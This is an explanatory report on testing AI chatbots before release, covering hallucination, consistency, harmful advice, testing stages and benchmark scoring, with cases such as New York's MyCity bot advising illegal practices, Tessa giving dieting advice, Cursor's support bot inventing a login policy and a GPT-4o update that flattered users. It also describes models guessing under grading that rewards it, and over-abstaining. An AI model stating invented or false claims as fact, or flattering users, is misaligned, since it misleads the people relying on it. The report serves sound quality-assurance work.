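# Testing AI product output before release: hallucination, inconsistency and user harm

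## What does it mean to test an AI product's output?

Products built on generative AI, such as chatbots and customer-service agents, write a new answer each time someone asks a question. Testing their output means asking the kinds of questions users will ask and judging whether the answers are good enough to release the product. Much of the vocabulary comes from software testing, but some of that field's assumptions fail when a language model writes the output.

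Suppose a shop puts a chatbot, the refund assistant, on its website to answer customers' questions from the shop's written policy. The policy allows customers to return goods within 30 days of purchase.

### How a language model produces an answer

A language model takes a stretch of text and calculates how likely each possible next token is. A token is a word or part of a word. The software that runs the model then picks one token at random, weighted by the probabilities, which is called sampling. It adds the token to the text and repeats the process until the answer is complete. Suppose a customer asks the refund assistant how long she has to return a kettle, and the answer so far is "You can return it within". The model might give "30" a probability of 0.97, "thirty" 0.02 and "14" 0.01. About one customer in a hundred would then be told 14 days instead of the correct 30.

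A setting called temperature controls how much chance enters the choice. Even at temperature zero, when the software always takes the most probable token, the same question often gets different answers. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a technical essay from the AI company Thinking Machines, traces the main cause to the way servers handle traffic. A server processes many users' requests together in a batch, the size of the batch changes with demand, and the size affects the order in which the chips add up numbers. Because computers round as they add, a different order can give a different result. For example, adding 0.1 to a 1 followed by twenty zeros and then subtracting the large number gives 0, while subtracting the large number from itself first and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. A tiny difference like this can change which token is most probable. Engineers can rewrite the calculations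 so that batch size no longer affects them, but a shop that rents a model over the internet does not control the servers. Even perfect repeatability would leave much of the problem, because customers word the same question in many ways and each wording is a new input.

If the tax on a £50 order is £10, a shop's checkout page should show £10 every time, so a tester can write down the expected result and compare. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) describes correctness for programs built on language models as "distributional rather than point-valued". Several different answers may be acceptable, and a test may pass on one run and fail on the next although nobody has changed anything. Software engineers use the term "test oracle problem" for the difficulty of deciding whether an observed output is right. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (Commey,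 2026) gives a simple example: "The capital of France is Paris" and "Paris serves as France's capital" carry the same information, but a program that compares them letter by letter will mark one of them wrong.

Testers also cannot list every acceptable answer in advance. Even if only two tokens were reasonable at each of 50 steps, there would be more than a quadrillion possible replies. Testers therefore check properties of an answer, such as whether it gives the period as 30 days and whether it promises anything that the policy does not contain. They also ask each question several times and record how often the answer passes. How much testing is enough remains unsettled. Programmers can measure the share of their code that a set of tests has run, but Huo and colleagues find no widely accepted equivalent for AI agents, which are programs in which a model takes several steps and uses other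 software.

### The model and the product around it

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a model, such as GPT-5, from a product, such as ChatGPT, which combines several models with a chat window, web access and other software. The distinction matters for testing because most companies that release an AI product did not build the model inside it.

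The shop, for instance, rents its model from an AI company and adds the rest. It writes a system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before the customer's first message, such as to be polite and to answer only from the policy. It adds a search step that finds the relevant passage of the policy and gives it to the model, which is called retrieval-augmented generation. It may also add filters that screen questions and answers, a memory of earlier conversations, and tools that let the model look up an order or issue a refund. *Rethinking Testing for LLM Applications* (2025) divides such products into three layers. By its account, conventional testing methods apply directly to the outer shell of ordinary code, need reinterpretation in the middle layer that assembles the prompts, and have to be replaced with new ones for the model itself.

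AI companies publish their models' scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with a marking scheme. A good score gives the shop reason to think that the model can read a returns policy. It doesn't show whether the search step fetches last year's version, or whether an instruction to be helpful leads the assistant to promise refunds it should refuse. *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (2026) makes the same criticism of well-known conversation benchmarks, which measure what a model can do but not whether an application is ready for release. Even tests of a complete system can overstate how well it works. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evaluation gap", in which AI systems do well in controlled tests and worse in real use.

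Commey's experiment shows how much a change to the prompt can affect output even when the model stays the same. He ran two small, freely available models on his own computer and gave each 30 questions to answer from supplied documents. One model, Qwen 2.5, passed 26 with a plain prompt but only 9 after he added some generic rules. The same rules raised its score from 4 to 22 on a task that required extracting data in a strict format, and they slightly improved the other model's score on the document questions, from 19 to 22. The test was small, its questions were synthetic, and a pass on the document task required only a citation mark and certain expected words, so the results don't reliably show how large the effect would be in a commercial product. They are still good evidence that a team cannot assume a sensible-looking change to a prompt is harmless.

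Something similar happened in public in July 2025, when Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, posted antisemitic and other extremist remarks. xAI blamed the system prompt and not the underlying model, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"*. The prompt included an outdated instruction by mistake, which led the bot to mirror the tone of the posts around it. Benchmarking the model on its own could not have exposed that instruction.

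For this reason, Goh, Khoo and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring What Matters*, recommend testing the whole product as a black box, which means sending in questions as a user would and judging only the answers. The team, from the Singapore government's technology agency, GovTech, tried this on two public-facing chatbots before release. IMDA's *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), voluntary guidance from Singapore's media and technology regulator, also recommends testing the components separately, since a correct answer may hide a fault. The refund assistant might correctly answer "30 days" because many shops allow 30 days, even though its search step had fetched the page on delivery charges. Tests of the answer alone would miss this fault until the shop changed its policy to, say, 45 days.

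### Four kinds of failure

A customer asks how long he has to return a jacket, and the assistant wrongly replies that he has 60 days. This is a hallucination: a statement that is false, or that the source given to the model does not support, presented as if it were sound. A claim can be true and still lack support. If the assistant had added that refunds arrive within five days, when the policy contains nothing about timing, the customer might well get his money in five days, but the assistant had no basis for the claim. Groundedness is the testers' term for the degree to which the supplied documents support each claim in an answer. Commey points out that a fully grounded answer is still wrong when the document is wrong. If the policy does not settle a question, the assistant should abstain, which means replying that it does not know instead of guessing.

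An assistant is consistent if it gives answers with the same content to repeated or equivalent questions, even if the wording differs. A tester can detect inconsistency only by comparing answers. For example, two customers each bought a lamp 35 days ago. One asks whether it is too late to return it, and the assistant says it is. The other asks whether she can still send hers back, and the assistant replies, "Yes, just pack it in its original box." The second reply is false, but a tester who tried only the first question would have passed the assistant. Consistent answers can also be false, as they would be if the assistant told every customer that the return window was 60 days.

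A reply can harm the user even if it gets the policy right. Suppose a customer writes that her new heater smells of burning and asks whether she can return it. The assistant replies, "You bought it 10 days ago, so you can return it. Keep using it until the courier comes." She can return the heater, but following the advice could start a fire. Harm can also be financial or psychological, and it can affect people who never used the product, such as a patient whose doctor relies on bad advice from an AI medical assistant.

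The last kind of failure is a mismatch with what users expect. A customer types "refund my kettle please", and the assistant replies, "You bought the kettle 12 days ago, so you qualify for a refund." The reply is true and contains nothing dangerous, but the customer closes the window believing the refund is on its way. In fact, the shop never gave the assistant a tool for issuing refunds. The reply would pass a check against the policy. To catch the failure, a tester has to know what the customer was trying to do and what she thought the assistant could do.

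### The stages of testing

Testing begins with written requirements. "Helpful" and "accurate" are too vague to test, so a team has to break them down. For a chatbot that answers from documents, Commey suggests "accurate" might mean that the retrieved documents support every factual claim, dates and numbers match the source, and the system declines to answer when the sources are insufficient. Some requirements are choices only the company can make. Goh and colleagues mention a refund chatbot whose owner may want it to decline any conversation about self-harm, even where its reply would have been safe and kind. The pass mark is also a choice, and IMDA rejects a universal one because a medical diagnosis tool needs more accuracy than a general enquiry desk. Writing requirements down reveals disagreements within the team about what the product should do, but it cannot show how the product behaves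 or identify needs that nobody on the team thought of.

The next stage is offline evaluation, in which the team runs a candidate version on a stored set of test inputs and grades the outputs, without involving real users. Simple code can do some of the grading, for example by checking that an answer contains the number 30. Human graders or a model judge, which is a second language model, grade the rest. The team can rerun the set after every change as a regression test, which checks whether the change has broken something that used to work. Offline evaluation finds known kinds of failure quickly and cheaply, but it cannot find failures on questions unlike those in the set. A high score may therefore mislead. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, warns of "false confidence" when the test questions do not match real usage.

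People who know the subject or the product then spend time talking to it. OpenAI staff call these sessions "vibe checks", according to the company's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). These testers can notice an odd tone or subtly poor advice that no one had thought to write a check for. But they can't tell how often such faults occur, because a few people can hold only a limited number of conversations, and two experts may disagree about the same one.

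In red teaming, testers deliberately try to provoke failures. The term comes from security work and suggests an attacker, but IMDA also counts benign red teaming, in which testers imitate ordinary users who ask confusing questions or change their minds mid-conversation. For the refund assistant, a tester might mention a purchase date, correct it five messages later and then ask about a return. In late 2024, IMDA brought together specialists from nine Asian countries to test language models in their own languages, and they found cultural bias in both everyday and adversarial use. Red teaming can show that a failure is possible and roughly how to trigger it, but not how many customers will encounter it.

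In an A/B test, the company gives a small share of real users the new version and compares their behaviour and ratings with those of other users. For the shop, this might show that customers with the new assistant phone the helpline less often. The test shows what users do and like, but it cannot by itself show why, or whether an answer they liked was true. A customer wrongly told that she has 60 days may well press the thumbs-up button. A/B tests are also slow. Anthropic puts the wait for a statistically meaningful result at days or weeks, and a product with few users may never get one.

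If the results are acceptable, the company moves to a staged rollout, gradually raising the share of users on the new version while staying ready to return to the old one. Rare failures are more likely to appear with more users. A fault that occurs once in 10,000 conversations has about a 2 percent chance of appearing in a test of 200, and a 63 percent chance of appearing in the first 10,000 real conversations. A staged rollout limits how many people a fault reaches while the company looks for it, but it cannot reveal faults that nobody notices or reports, or harm that takes longer to appear than the rollout lasts.

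Monitoring continues for as long as the product is in use. The company tracks errors, complaints and samples of real conversations, partly because the product can change even when the company does nothing. Commey notes that providers update their models, sometimes without explicit version numbers. Monitoring shows what people actually ask and how well the product answers, but it cannot prevent the first failure, which reaches a customer before anyone at the company sees it. Live conversations also have no reference answers, so somebody at the shop still has to read the reply about the lamp, compare it with the policy and notice that it is wrong. The team can then add the question to its offline set, and the next version has to pass it before release.

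## What has gone wrong in products released with weak testing?

Reporters and users have exposed many faulty AI products by typing in ordinary questions and checking the answers, as a tester would. It is harder to establish how much testing the owners had done before release.

### New York City's business chatbot

In October 2023 New York City announced a chatbot on its MyCity website to answer business owners' questions about city rules. It ran on Microsoft's Azure AI service, and the city promised "trusted information" from more than 2,000 of its web pages. Five months later, reporters from The Markup, a technology news organisation, tested it. According to their article *Businesses Are Being Told to Break the Law*, the chatbot told owners that they could take workers' tips, refuse cash and turn away tenants who pay with housing vouchers. All three are illegal in New York, with narrow exceptions.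 One reporter got the right answer about vouchers, but ten colleagues who asked the same question all got the wrong one.

Others soon found more errors. Entrepreneur magazine found that the chatbot misstated a rule on credit card surcharges that had taken effect that February. Offenhartz (2024), in *New York City’s AI chatbot has been telling businesses to break the law*, reported that its answers allowed a restaurant to serve cheese that a rat had bitten. Mayor Eric Adams kept the chatbot online and defended fixing products after release: "Anyone that knows technology knows this is how it's done." Julia Stoyanovich, a computer scientist at New York University, called that approach "reckless and irresponsible".

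New York City relabelled its chatbot "a beta product" and told visitors not to treat its answers as legal or professional advice. The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active* reports that the chatbot still said yes when journalists asked whether they could use it for professional business advice.

Little evidence of testing before the launch has emerged. At a council hearing in October 2024 (transcribed by citymeetings.nyc), a council member asked what testing the city had done, and the official from the city's technology office said he would have to ask his colleagues. The office later gave auditors a one-page summary of a test from 2023. According to the New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation’s MyCity System* (2025), the summary had too little detail to show whether anyone had looked for inaccurate or inconsistent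 answers.

In their own checks, the auditors asked the chatbot about business rubbish collection. It first replied that it had no information, then gave a detailed answer when they repeated the question. Typing "nyc" instead of "NYC" could also change the reply. The technology office claimed accuracy above 95 percent, but the auditors objected that it had divided by the number of prompts recorded instead of the number of questions asked. They calculated an accuracy of between 84.8 and 92.7 percent for August 2025.

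The auditors and the office also disagreed about user ratings. In July and August 2025, people asked more than 2,200 questions but rated only 70 answers, 50 of them negatively. The auditors concluded that 71 percent of those who gave feedback were dissatisfied, while the office put negative feedback at about 2.25 percent of all responses, which is close to 50 divided by 2,200. Neither figure measures accuracy, because most users gave no rating, and users who don't know an answer is wrong, such as a restaurant owner told that he may refuse cash, have no reason to complain.

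The next mayor, Zohran Mamdani, called the chatbot "functionally unusable", and by 4 February 2026 the city had taken it down, as The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026) reported. Building its foundations had cost nearly $600,000. A much cheaper test would have found the problem: the city's lawyers could have written 50 questions about well-known business laws, with the correct answers, and had someone ask the chatbot each one ten times. The questions would surely have covered the minimum wage, which the chatbot could not state correctly.

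### Google's AI Overviews on health

In May 2024, Google opened AI Overviews, the generated summaries that appear above its search results, to everyone in the United States. In a post that month, *AI Overviews: About last week*, Google said it had tested the feature with red teaming, evaluations on samples of typical searches, and a trial on a share of live traffic. Users still quickly found absurd results, including advice to stick cheese to pizza with glue. Another overview answered "How many rocks should I eat?" by drawing on a satirical article. Google pointed out that practically nobody had asked that question before, so a sample of typical searches would not have contained it.

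That defence does not fit the health summaries that the Guardian investigated in January 2026. People who have just received test results may well search for "what is the normal range for liver blood tests". The overview gave them a mass of numbers without accounting for age, sex, ethnicity or nationality, according to the Guardian's report, reprinted in the Irish Examiner as *Google removes some AI summaries after users’ health put at risk*. Vanessa Hebditch of the British Liver Trust, a charity, said the summary also did not warn that people with serious liver disease can have normal results. A reader could wrongly conclude that she was healthy and skip a follow-up appointment.

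Google removed the overviews for that search and for another, on "liver function tests". The Guardian found that "lft reference range", a search for much the same information, still produced one. Google had said in its 2024 post that it does not simply fix queries one by one. This time it declined to discuss individual removals, so outsiders can't tell what else it changed.

Google did not accept that its summaries were generally unreliable. In *Google Pulls Some Health-Related AI Overviews* (2026), a spokesperson told Gizmodo that "the vast majority provide accurate information". The spokesperson said Google's clinicians had reviewed the examples and found that in many instances the information was "not inaccurate" and high-quality websites supported it. Google left up other summaries, on cancer and mental health, that experts had called dangerous, saying they linked to reputable sources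 and told people when to seek expert advice. The Guardian later reported, in the Irish Examiner's *Google puts users at risk by downplaying health disclaimers under AI Overviews*, that these warnings do not appear when users first see the advice.

Google and its critics could both be right about the liver figures. A range can be correct for many adults and match a good website, yet still mislead someone of a different age or sex. The summary would therefore have passed a groundedness check. To catch the fault, Google could have asked a liver specialist what a safe answer must contain, such as a warning that normal results do not rule out disease. It could then have checked for that warning in the answers to a paraphrase set, which is a group of differently worded versions of the same question.

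### Tessa, the eating-disorder chatbot

In another case, careful researchers had tested a chatbot, but the company running it then changed it. Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft, a clinical psychologist at Washington University, helped lead the team that built Tessa, a chatbot meant to help prevent eating disorders, with funding from the National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), an American charity. The version the team studied could only choose among replies that people had written in advance, according to Michigan Public's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice* (2023). In 2022 Cass, the company that ran Tessa, added generative AI to write new answers. NEDA says nobody told it about the change, but Cass's founder, Michiel Rauws, says NEDA's contract covered it.

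In May 2023 the National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA) was preparing to close its telephone helpline and was promoting its chatbot, Tessa. Sharon Maxwell, a consultant who had struggled with an eating disorder for years, tried it. When she asked how it supported people with eating disorders, and then asked for more detail, Tessa told her that she could lose one to two pounds a week, and that she should eat no more than 2,000 calories a day and keep a daily deficit of 500 to 1,000 calories. Maxwell explained that a focus on losing weight fuels eating disorders, though the advice would sound ordinary to most people. NEDA took Tessa down less than 24 hours after she sent it screenshots, and acknowledged in a statement quoted by Fortune (2023) that the chatbot "may have given information that was harmful".

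An earlier warning came in October 2022, when the head of another eating-disorder charity complained that Tessa was urging her to choose "healthy" snacks over crisps. Rauws says that reply came from the prewritten script, but Fitzsimmons-Craft denies that her team wrote it. They probably had no shared record of what the live version contained, since they disagree about where the text came from.

The original study may have been sound, but it predated the upgrade, so its results did not cover the upgraded software. Cass or NEDA needed to run a regression test after the upgrade, beginning with the sort of opening question that Maxwell asked. The grading could have been simple, because a few lines of code can flag any reply that contains a calorie limit or a weight-loss target, and no reply from Tessa should have contained either.

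### Cursor's invented login policy

Cursor is an AI coding assistant made by the startup Anysphere. In April 2025, customers noticed that switching between devices logged them out. One wrote to customer support and received an email from "Sam", a chatbot, falsely stating that Cursor allowed "one device per subscription as a core security feature" (quoted in eWeek). *A customer support AI went rogue* (Goldman, 2025) reports that customers spread the news on Reddit and Hacker News, and that some said they had cancelled their subscriptions.

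Michael Truell, a co-founder of Anysphere, apologised on Reddit. "We have no such policy," he wrote, in a post reproduced in Slashdot's *Cursor AI's Own Support Bot Hallucinated Its Usage Policy*. He suspected that a recent security change was causing the logouts. Truell later said that the company had refunded the customer and now labelled AI-written emails, according to Fanatical Futurist's *Another AI bot causes a mess after inventing a company policy* (2025). It is not known whether or how Anysphere tested the bot.

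Testers could not have written a question about a bug that did not yet exist, but they could have asked about other things that the company's documents did not explain, to see whether the bot declined to answer. For the refund assistant, a tester might ask why the shop's website emptied their basket overnight. The returns policy contains nothing about baskets, so the assistant should reply that it doesn't know and offer to transfer the conversation to a member of staff. It fails the test if it invents an explanation, such as that baskets expire at midnight. The risk was publicly known by 2025, since a Canadian tribunal had held Air Canada liable in 2024 for a refund rule that its chatbot misstated.

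### America.gov

On 29 September 2026 President Donald Trump launched America.gov, a chatbot for information about the federal government. Raw Story's *Trump's ‘woke’ government chatbot sparks mockery hours after launch for 'betraying' him* (2026) reported that users noticed within hours that it had called him "former President Donald J. Trump". Any list of test questions for such a product should include who the president is. That question alone might not have exposed the fault, because a model can answer it correctly and still use the wrong title elsewhere, so the testers would also have had to search the chatbot's other answers for it.

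The chatbot's treatment of politics attracted more attention. On the first day, users asked whether there had been widespread fraud in the 2020 election, which Trump falsely claims to have won. The chatbot correctly replied that official federal assessments had found no fraud large enough to change the outcome. A day later, it answered the same question by refusing to comment on past elections, according to an AFP report carried by The Straits Times, *US government’s new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026). Raw Story's *Trump chatbot reprogrammed to stop contradicting his lies* (2026) credits Daniel Dale, a CNN fact-checker, with reporting the change. AFP could not establish whether officials had altered the settings. The White House did not address that question but promised continued updates. The chatbot continued to contradict Trump's claims about inflation.

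Two single answers cannot show whether the product changed or its answers varied by chance. If someone had asked the question 20 times each day and received 20 answers and then 20 refusals, a change would be much more likely than chance. If officials did step in, they had evidently not decided before the launch how the chatbot should handle questions that embarrassed the president. They would have had to decide if they had briefly tested it on contested subjects. The Digital Democracy Institute of the Americas judged the first day's answers generally evidence-based, so the later version served users worse on that question.

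### How much the five cases prove

Of these cases, only Tessa comes close to showing that a product failed because its owner tested too little, since the public was using a different version from the one researchers had studied. New York's one-page summary suggests thin testing but does not prove it. Google reports extensive testing, and no comparable information has emerged about Cursor or America.gov. Products can also fail after passing their tests, as an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o model did in 2025 when it began to flatter users.

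The cases also lack a comparison group. Suppose newspapers report ten faulty chatbots, eight of which had little testing. If eight in ten of all chatbots have little testing, that pattern would appear even if testing made no difference. To find out whether testing matters, researchers would have to know how companies tested the products that never made the news.

The proposed tests are easier to think of in hindsight. A team that wrote 200 health questions for Google could well have left out liver tests, since people search for so many other things. Hindsight matters much less for MyCity, because a business chatbot exists to explain topics like tips, wages and cash, and a tester would not have needed luck to ask about them. It also matters little for Tessa, because Maxwell began with about the most obvious question a visitor could ask.

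Nobody can calculate a failure rate from these stories either. The Markup's reporters chose their own questions instead of drawing a random sample of what business owners had asked. Google reported in 2024 that overviews broke its content policies on fewer than one in 7 million of the unique queries where they appeared. But that figure counts only material that Google judged harmful, obscene or otherwise against its rules, not every mistake. Even a product that misleads users in only one answer in a million will give a thousand misleading answers in a billion, which is enough for a newspaper investigation.

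### What incident databases can add

Several organisations collect cases like these. The AI Incident Database, where the Cursor affair is number 1039, relies on press reports and public submissions. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that automatically gathers and classifies incidents from news stories.

Incident classifications should be read with care. The OECD's *NYC MyCity Chatbot Gives Dangerous, Illegal Advice to Businesses* includes an AI-generated summary of the case and explanation of why it counts as an incident. In the explanation, the harm counts as having already happened because users received wrong information. But The Markup, which broke the story, wrote that it was hard to know whether anyone had acted on the answers.

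In other cases the loss is clear. Inland Fireworks, an Australian company, asked ChatGPT how to contest the seizure of $80,000 worth of fireworks and received a wrong email address for the tribunal, according to Bureau of AI's *ChatGPT gave Inland Fireworks a wrong email address* (2026). The company missed its deadline, and the tribunal refused to extend it. The public knows about that loss because a commissioner had to rule on it. Counting this case and MyCity as one entry each shows little about how much damage either caused.

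Many failures never reach an incident database. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) describes the stages a failure must pass through first, which include somebody recognising the harm as an AI failure and somebody reporting it. The biases at each stage multiply. If a shocking chatbot reply had a 50 percent chance of passing each of three stages, and an unfair credit score had a 10 percent chance, one in eight of the shocking replies would enter the database but only one in a thousand of the unfair scores. The database would then hold 125 times as many shocking replies as unfair scores, even if the two were equally common.

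Studies of real databases describe similar distortions. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which examined 1,901 incidents, warns that relying on the media overrepresents large, English-speaking companies. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) looked at 1,331 incidents involving children and argues that sudden, alarming events crowd out slow harms such as growing dependence on a chatbot. Incident counts could also rise or fall over time without any change in the products. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) points out that public interest in AI brings in more reports, while individual failures may attract less coverage as the technology becomes routine.

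*Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) recommends calculating the range of results that unreported incidents could produce. For example, 1,000 lightly tested products might have 20 reported incidents, and 1,000 well-tested products might have 10. If up to half of the incidents in either group went unreported, the true numbers could be 20 and 20, or 40 and 10, so light testing might make no difference or might quadruple the risk. In practice, this calculation can't be done because incident databases do not record how many products exist or how their makers tested them. The paper recommends getting failure rates from tests with known error rates, or from companies that log near misses, as aviation does through confidential reporting.

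The causes of incidents are mostly missing from public records too. According to *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025), public databases hold broad descriptions, while developers keep the detailed records. The European Union's AI Act has begun to require serious incident reports from providers of AI systems with "systemic risk". Under a draft of the accompanying code of practice, these reports would include the chain of events and a root cause analysis. The requirement would not normally cover an ordinary shop's chatbot.

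Databases are more useful as a source of test questions, because one documented case is enough to show that a failure can happen. The shop's team could read the entries on customer-service bots before releasing the refund assistant. The Cursor entry would give them a reason to ask the assistant about something the returns policy doesn't cover, and the MyCity entry would give them a reason to ask every question more than once.

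## How are false and unsupported statements detected?

A tester can compare an answer with the facts, to see whether it is true, or with the documents the product received, to see whether it is grounded. An answer can pass one test and fail the other, although people often confuse the two.

### Truth and groundedness

Suppose the shop announces in November that customers can return Christmas presents until 31 January, but nobody adds this to the policy that the refund assistant reads. A customer who bought a scarf as a present on 1 December asks how long she has to return it. If the assistant replies "30 days", the answer is false even though the policy supports it. If it replies "until 31 January", perhaps because many shops have that rule, the answer is true but the policy doesn't support it.

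The false answer matches the shop's policy, which is out of date and needs correcting. Testing only for groundedness would not reveal this. The true answer shows a problem with the assistant, which went beyond its documents and may guess wrongly next time. If the shop tested only for truth, it would count such lucky guesses as successes.

Released AI products make both false and unsupported statements. In 2025 the BBC asked Microsoft's Copilot whether to worry about bird flu, and Copilot replied that a vaccine trial was under way in Oxford. Its source was a BBC article from 2006, according to *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study that the European Broadcasting Union ran with the BBC.

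Groundedness is usually easier to test automatically than truth, because the checker needs only the answer and the documents and doesn't have to find out what is true.

### Questions with known answers

The simplest way to detect false statements is to ask a model questions whose answers the tester already knows. The Open Data Institute (ODI), a British research organisation, tested 11 models with CitizenQuery-UK, a set of more than 22,000 question-and-answer pairs generated from the government website gov.uk. It measured how often the models were factually right, how often they abstained and how wordy they were. The ODI concluded that high variance and "long tails" in the results (a few very bad answers that a good average can hide) undermine trust.

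This method works poorly on obscure subjects, where models are most likely to make things up and reliable answers are hardest to find. *PhantomBench* (2026) avoids this problem by asking about concepts that do not exist, so any confident explanation must be false. Models behaved much as they did when asked about rare but real concepts, which suggests that invented ones are a fair substitute. The shop could do the same by inventing a "Copper Club" and asking the refund assistant how many extra days its members get.

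AA-Omniscience (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a test from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, measures both what models know and how often they guess. It has 6,000 difficult questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software, science and the humanities, each with a short, exact answer. The models have no web access and are told to answer only if confident, because abstaining is better than being wrong. A second model grades each answer. For a question on the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place, the correct answer is 24.8 million British thermal units per short ton, "25" is partially correct and "28.0" is incorrect.

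Accuracy is the share of all questions that a model answers correctly, and the abstention rate is the share that it declines to answer. The test's "hallucination rate" is the number of incorrect answers divided by the number of questions that the model did not answer correctly, including those it declined. The Omniscience Index is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of incorrect ones.

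Suppose two models each answer 100 questions, with no partially correct answers:

| | Correct | Incorrect | Declined | Accuracy | Abstention rate | Hallucination rate | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60 | 32 | 8 | 60% | 8% | 80% | 28 |
| Model B | 40 | 6 | 54 | 40% | 54% | 10% | 34 |

Model A answers more questions correctly than Model B, but it also guesses far more often. About a third of its answers are false, compared with about an eighth of Model B's. A shop might prefer Model B because staff can handle the questions it declines.

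The same thing happened among real models when the test came out in November 2025. GPT-5, at a high reasoning setting, answered 39 percent of questions correctly and had a hallucination rate of 81 percent, so it answered about 49 percent of all questions wrongly. Claude 4.1 Opus was slightly less accurate, at 36 percent, but it had the highest index score, just 4.8, which implies that it answered only about 31 percent wrongly.

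Hallucination rates still varied widely among leading models in autumn 2026. Artificial Analysis (November 2026), in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...*, gave OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra a rate of 59 percent at maximum effort, the setting at which it reasons longest before answering. In late October, in *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...*, the firm reported 50 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11 percent for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 4 percent for Gemini 4 Argon. The rate is the share of false answers among the questions a model did not get right, so a model with a rate of 59 percent that got 80 percent of the questions right would have answered about 12 percent of all questions falsely.

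Other tests calculate the hallucination rate differently. *KGHaluBench* (2026) counts hallucinations as a share of all questions. Two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, both scored 38.8 percent on its measure of correct answers, but Llama had a hallucination rate of 30 percent and Gemma 59 percent, because Llama abstained far more often. Under the AA-Omniscience formula, the same results would give rates of about 49 and 96 percent. Published rates are therefore comparable only if they use the same denominator.

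A product can also achieve a low hallucination rate by declining so many questions that it is useless. Jackson and colleagues point out that a model that declined every question would score zero on their index, enough to rank fourth among the 36 models they tested. On *KGHaluBench*, GPT-5-Mini and Claude Sonnet 4 each declined about half of the questions. *When Should LLMs Abstain?* (2026) therefore recommends reporting how many questions a model answers together with the error rate on those answers. For the refund assistant, this might read "answers 85 percent of questions, and 2 percent of those answers are false".

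### Why models guess

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that the usual way of grading models encourages them to guess. Three of the four authors worked at OpenAI. Their explanation begins with pretraining, when a model learns the patterns of a huge collection of text. Some facts follow no pattern. For example, a person's name doesn't help predict her birthday. The paper proves that a model fitted closely to its training text will make errors on such facts even if the text contains no errors.

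The proof compares writing with sorting. A model that produced only valid statements could also be used to sort valid statements from false ones, since it would give the false ones very low probabilities. Where the training text offers no clue for sorting them, the model must therefore make errors when it writes. The error rate in writing is at least about twice the error rate in sorting. One consequence is that if 20 percent of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, the model should get at least 20 percent of birthdays wrong.

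Developers could use further training to teach the model to admit ignorance instead of making these errors, but Kalai and colleagues argue that most benchmarks discourage this. A typical benchmark gives one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 10 percent chance of naming the right birthday would earn 0.1 points on average by guessing and none by abstaining, so a developer who wants a high score has a reason to prefer guessing. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and one gave partial credit.

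Its remedy is to subtract points for wrong answers and state the penalty in the question. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer loses *k* points. If the model's chance of being right is *p*, its average score from answering is *p* − (1 − *p*)*k*. Answering scores higher than abstaining only when this average is above zero, which requires *p*/(1 − *p*) to be greater than *k*. If the tester wants the model to answer only when its confidence exceeds a threshold *t*, she should therefore set *k* to *t*/(1 − *t*).

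At a threshold of 0.75, the penalty for a wrong answer is 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. (The paper misprints this as 2.) A model that is 80 percent sure would gain 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points on average by answering, so it should answer. One that is 70 percent sure would lose 0.2 points on average, so it should abstain. The Omniscience Index uses a penalty of 1, so answering gains points on average when the model is more than 50 percent sure.

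The shop can use the formula in reverse. If a correct answer saves £1 of staff time and a false promise costs the shop £9 on average, the right penalty is 9 and the assistant should answer only when it is more than 90 percent sure. The shop can apply that penalty when it compares two versions of the assistant, even though the underlying model's developer graded it differently.

Some researchers think this account puts too much weight on incentives. *Incentives or Ontology?* (2025) argues that hallucination comes from the basic nature of generative models, and rejects the assumption that a model holds knowledge of the world that better scoring could bring out. Kalai and colleagues also trace the errors to pretraining, so part of this criticism doesn't apply to their account. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites evidence against the rest. On multiple-choice and true-or-false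 questions, larger models' estimates of their own chance of being right match their actual accuracy reasonably well, so developers have some signal they can use to train models to abstain.

The same paper describes a 2024 proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can avoid hallucination on every possible input. But the proof does not show how many of a shop's customers will receive a false answer. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that basic limits guarantee some hallucination and that poor grading adds to it. It also points out that developers train models partly on human ratings, and that people often prefer a confident answer to a hesitant one. A developer could therefore fix every benchmark and still train a model to present guesses as facts.

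*Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) reports a 50-question test in which older OpenAI models were instructed to abstain when they lacked evidence. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini answered none of the questions they should have declined, but they also declined 10 percent of those they could have answered. The AA-Omniscience results are less encouraging. Despite a similar instruction, some leading models guess on more than half of the questions they fail to answer correctly.

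The gap between 4 and 59 percent suggests that language models don't inevitably guess at a high rate, since all these products use them. It doesn't show that grading caused the difference. To test that directly, researchers would have to train copies of one model under different scoring rules and compare how often they guess.

### Checking an answer claim by claim

Comparing a reply with a known answer works best when the correct reply is a date, a number or a name. Most chatbot replies are longer and mix true and false statements, so testers split each reply into single claims and check each claim against a source.

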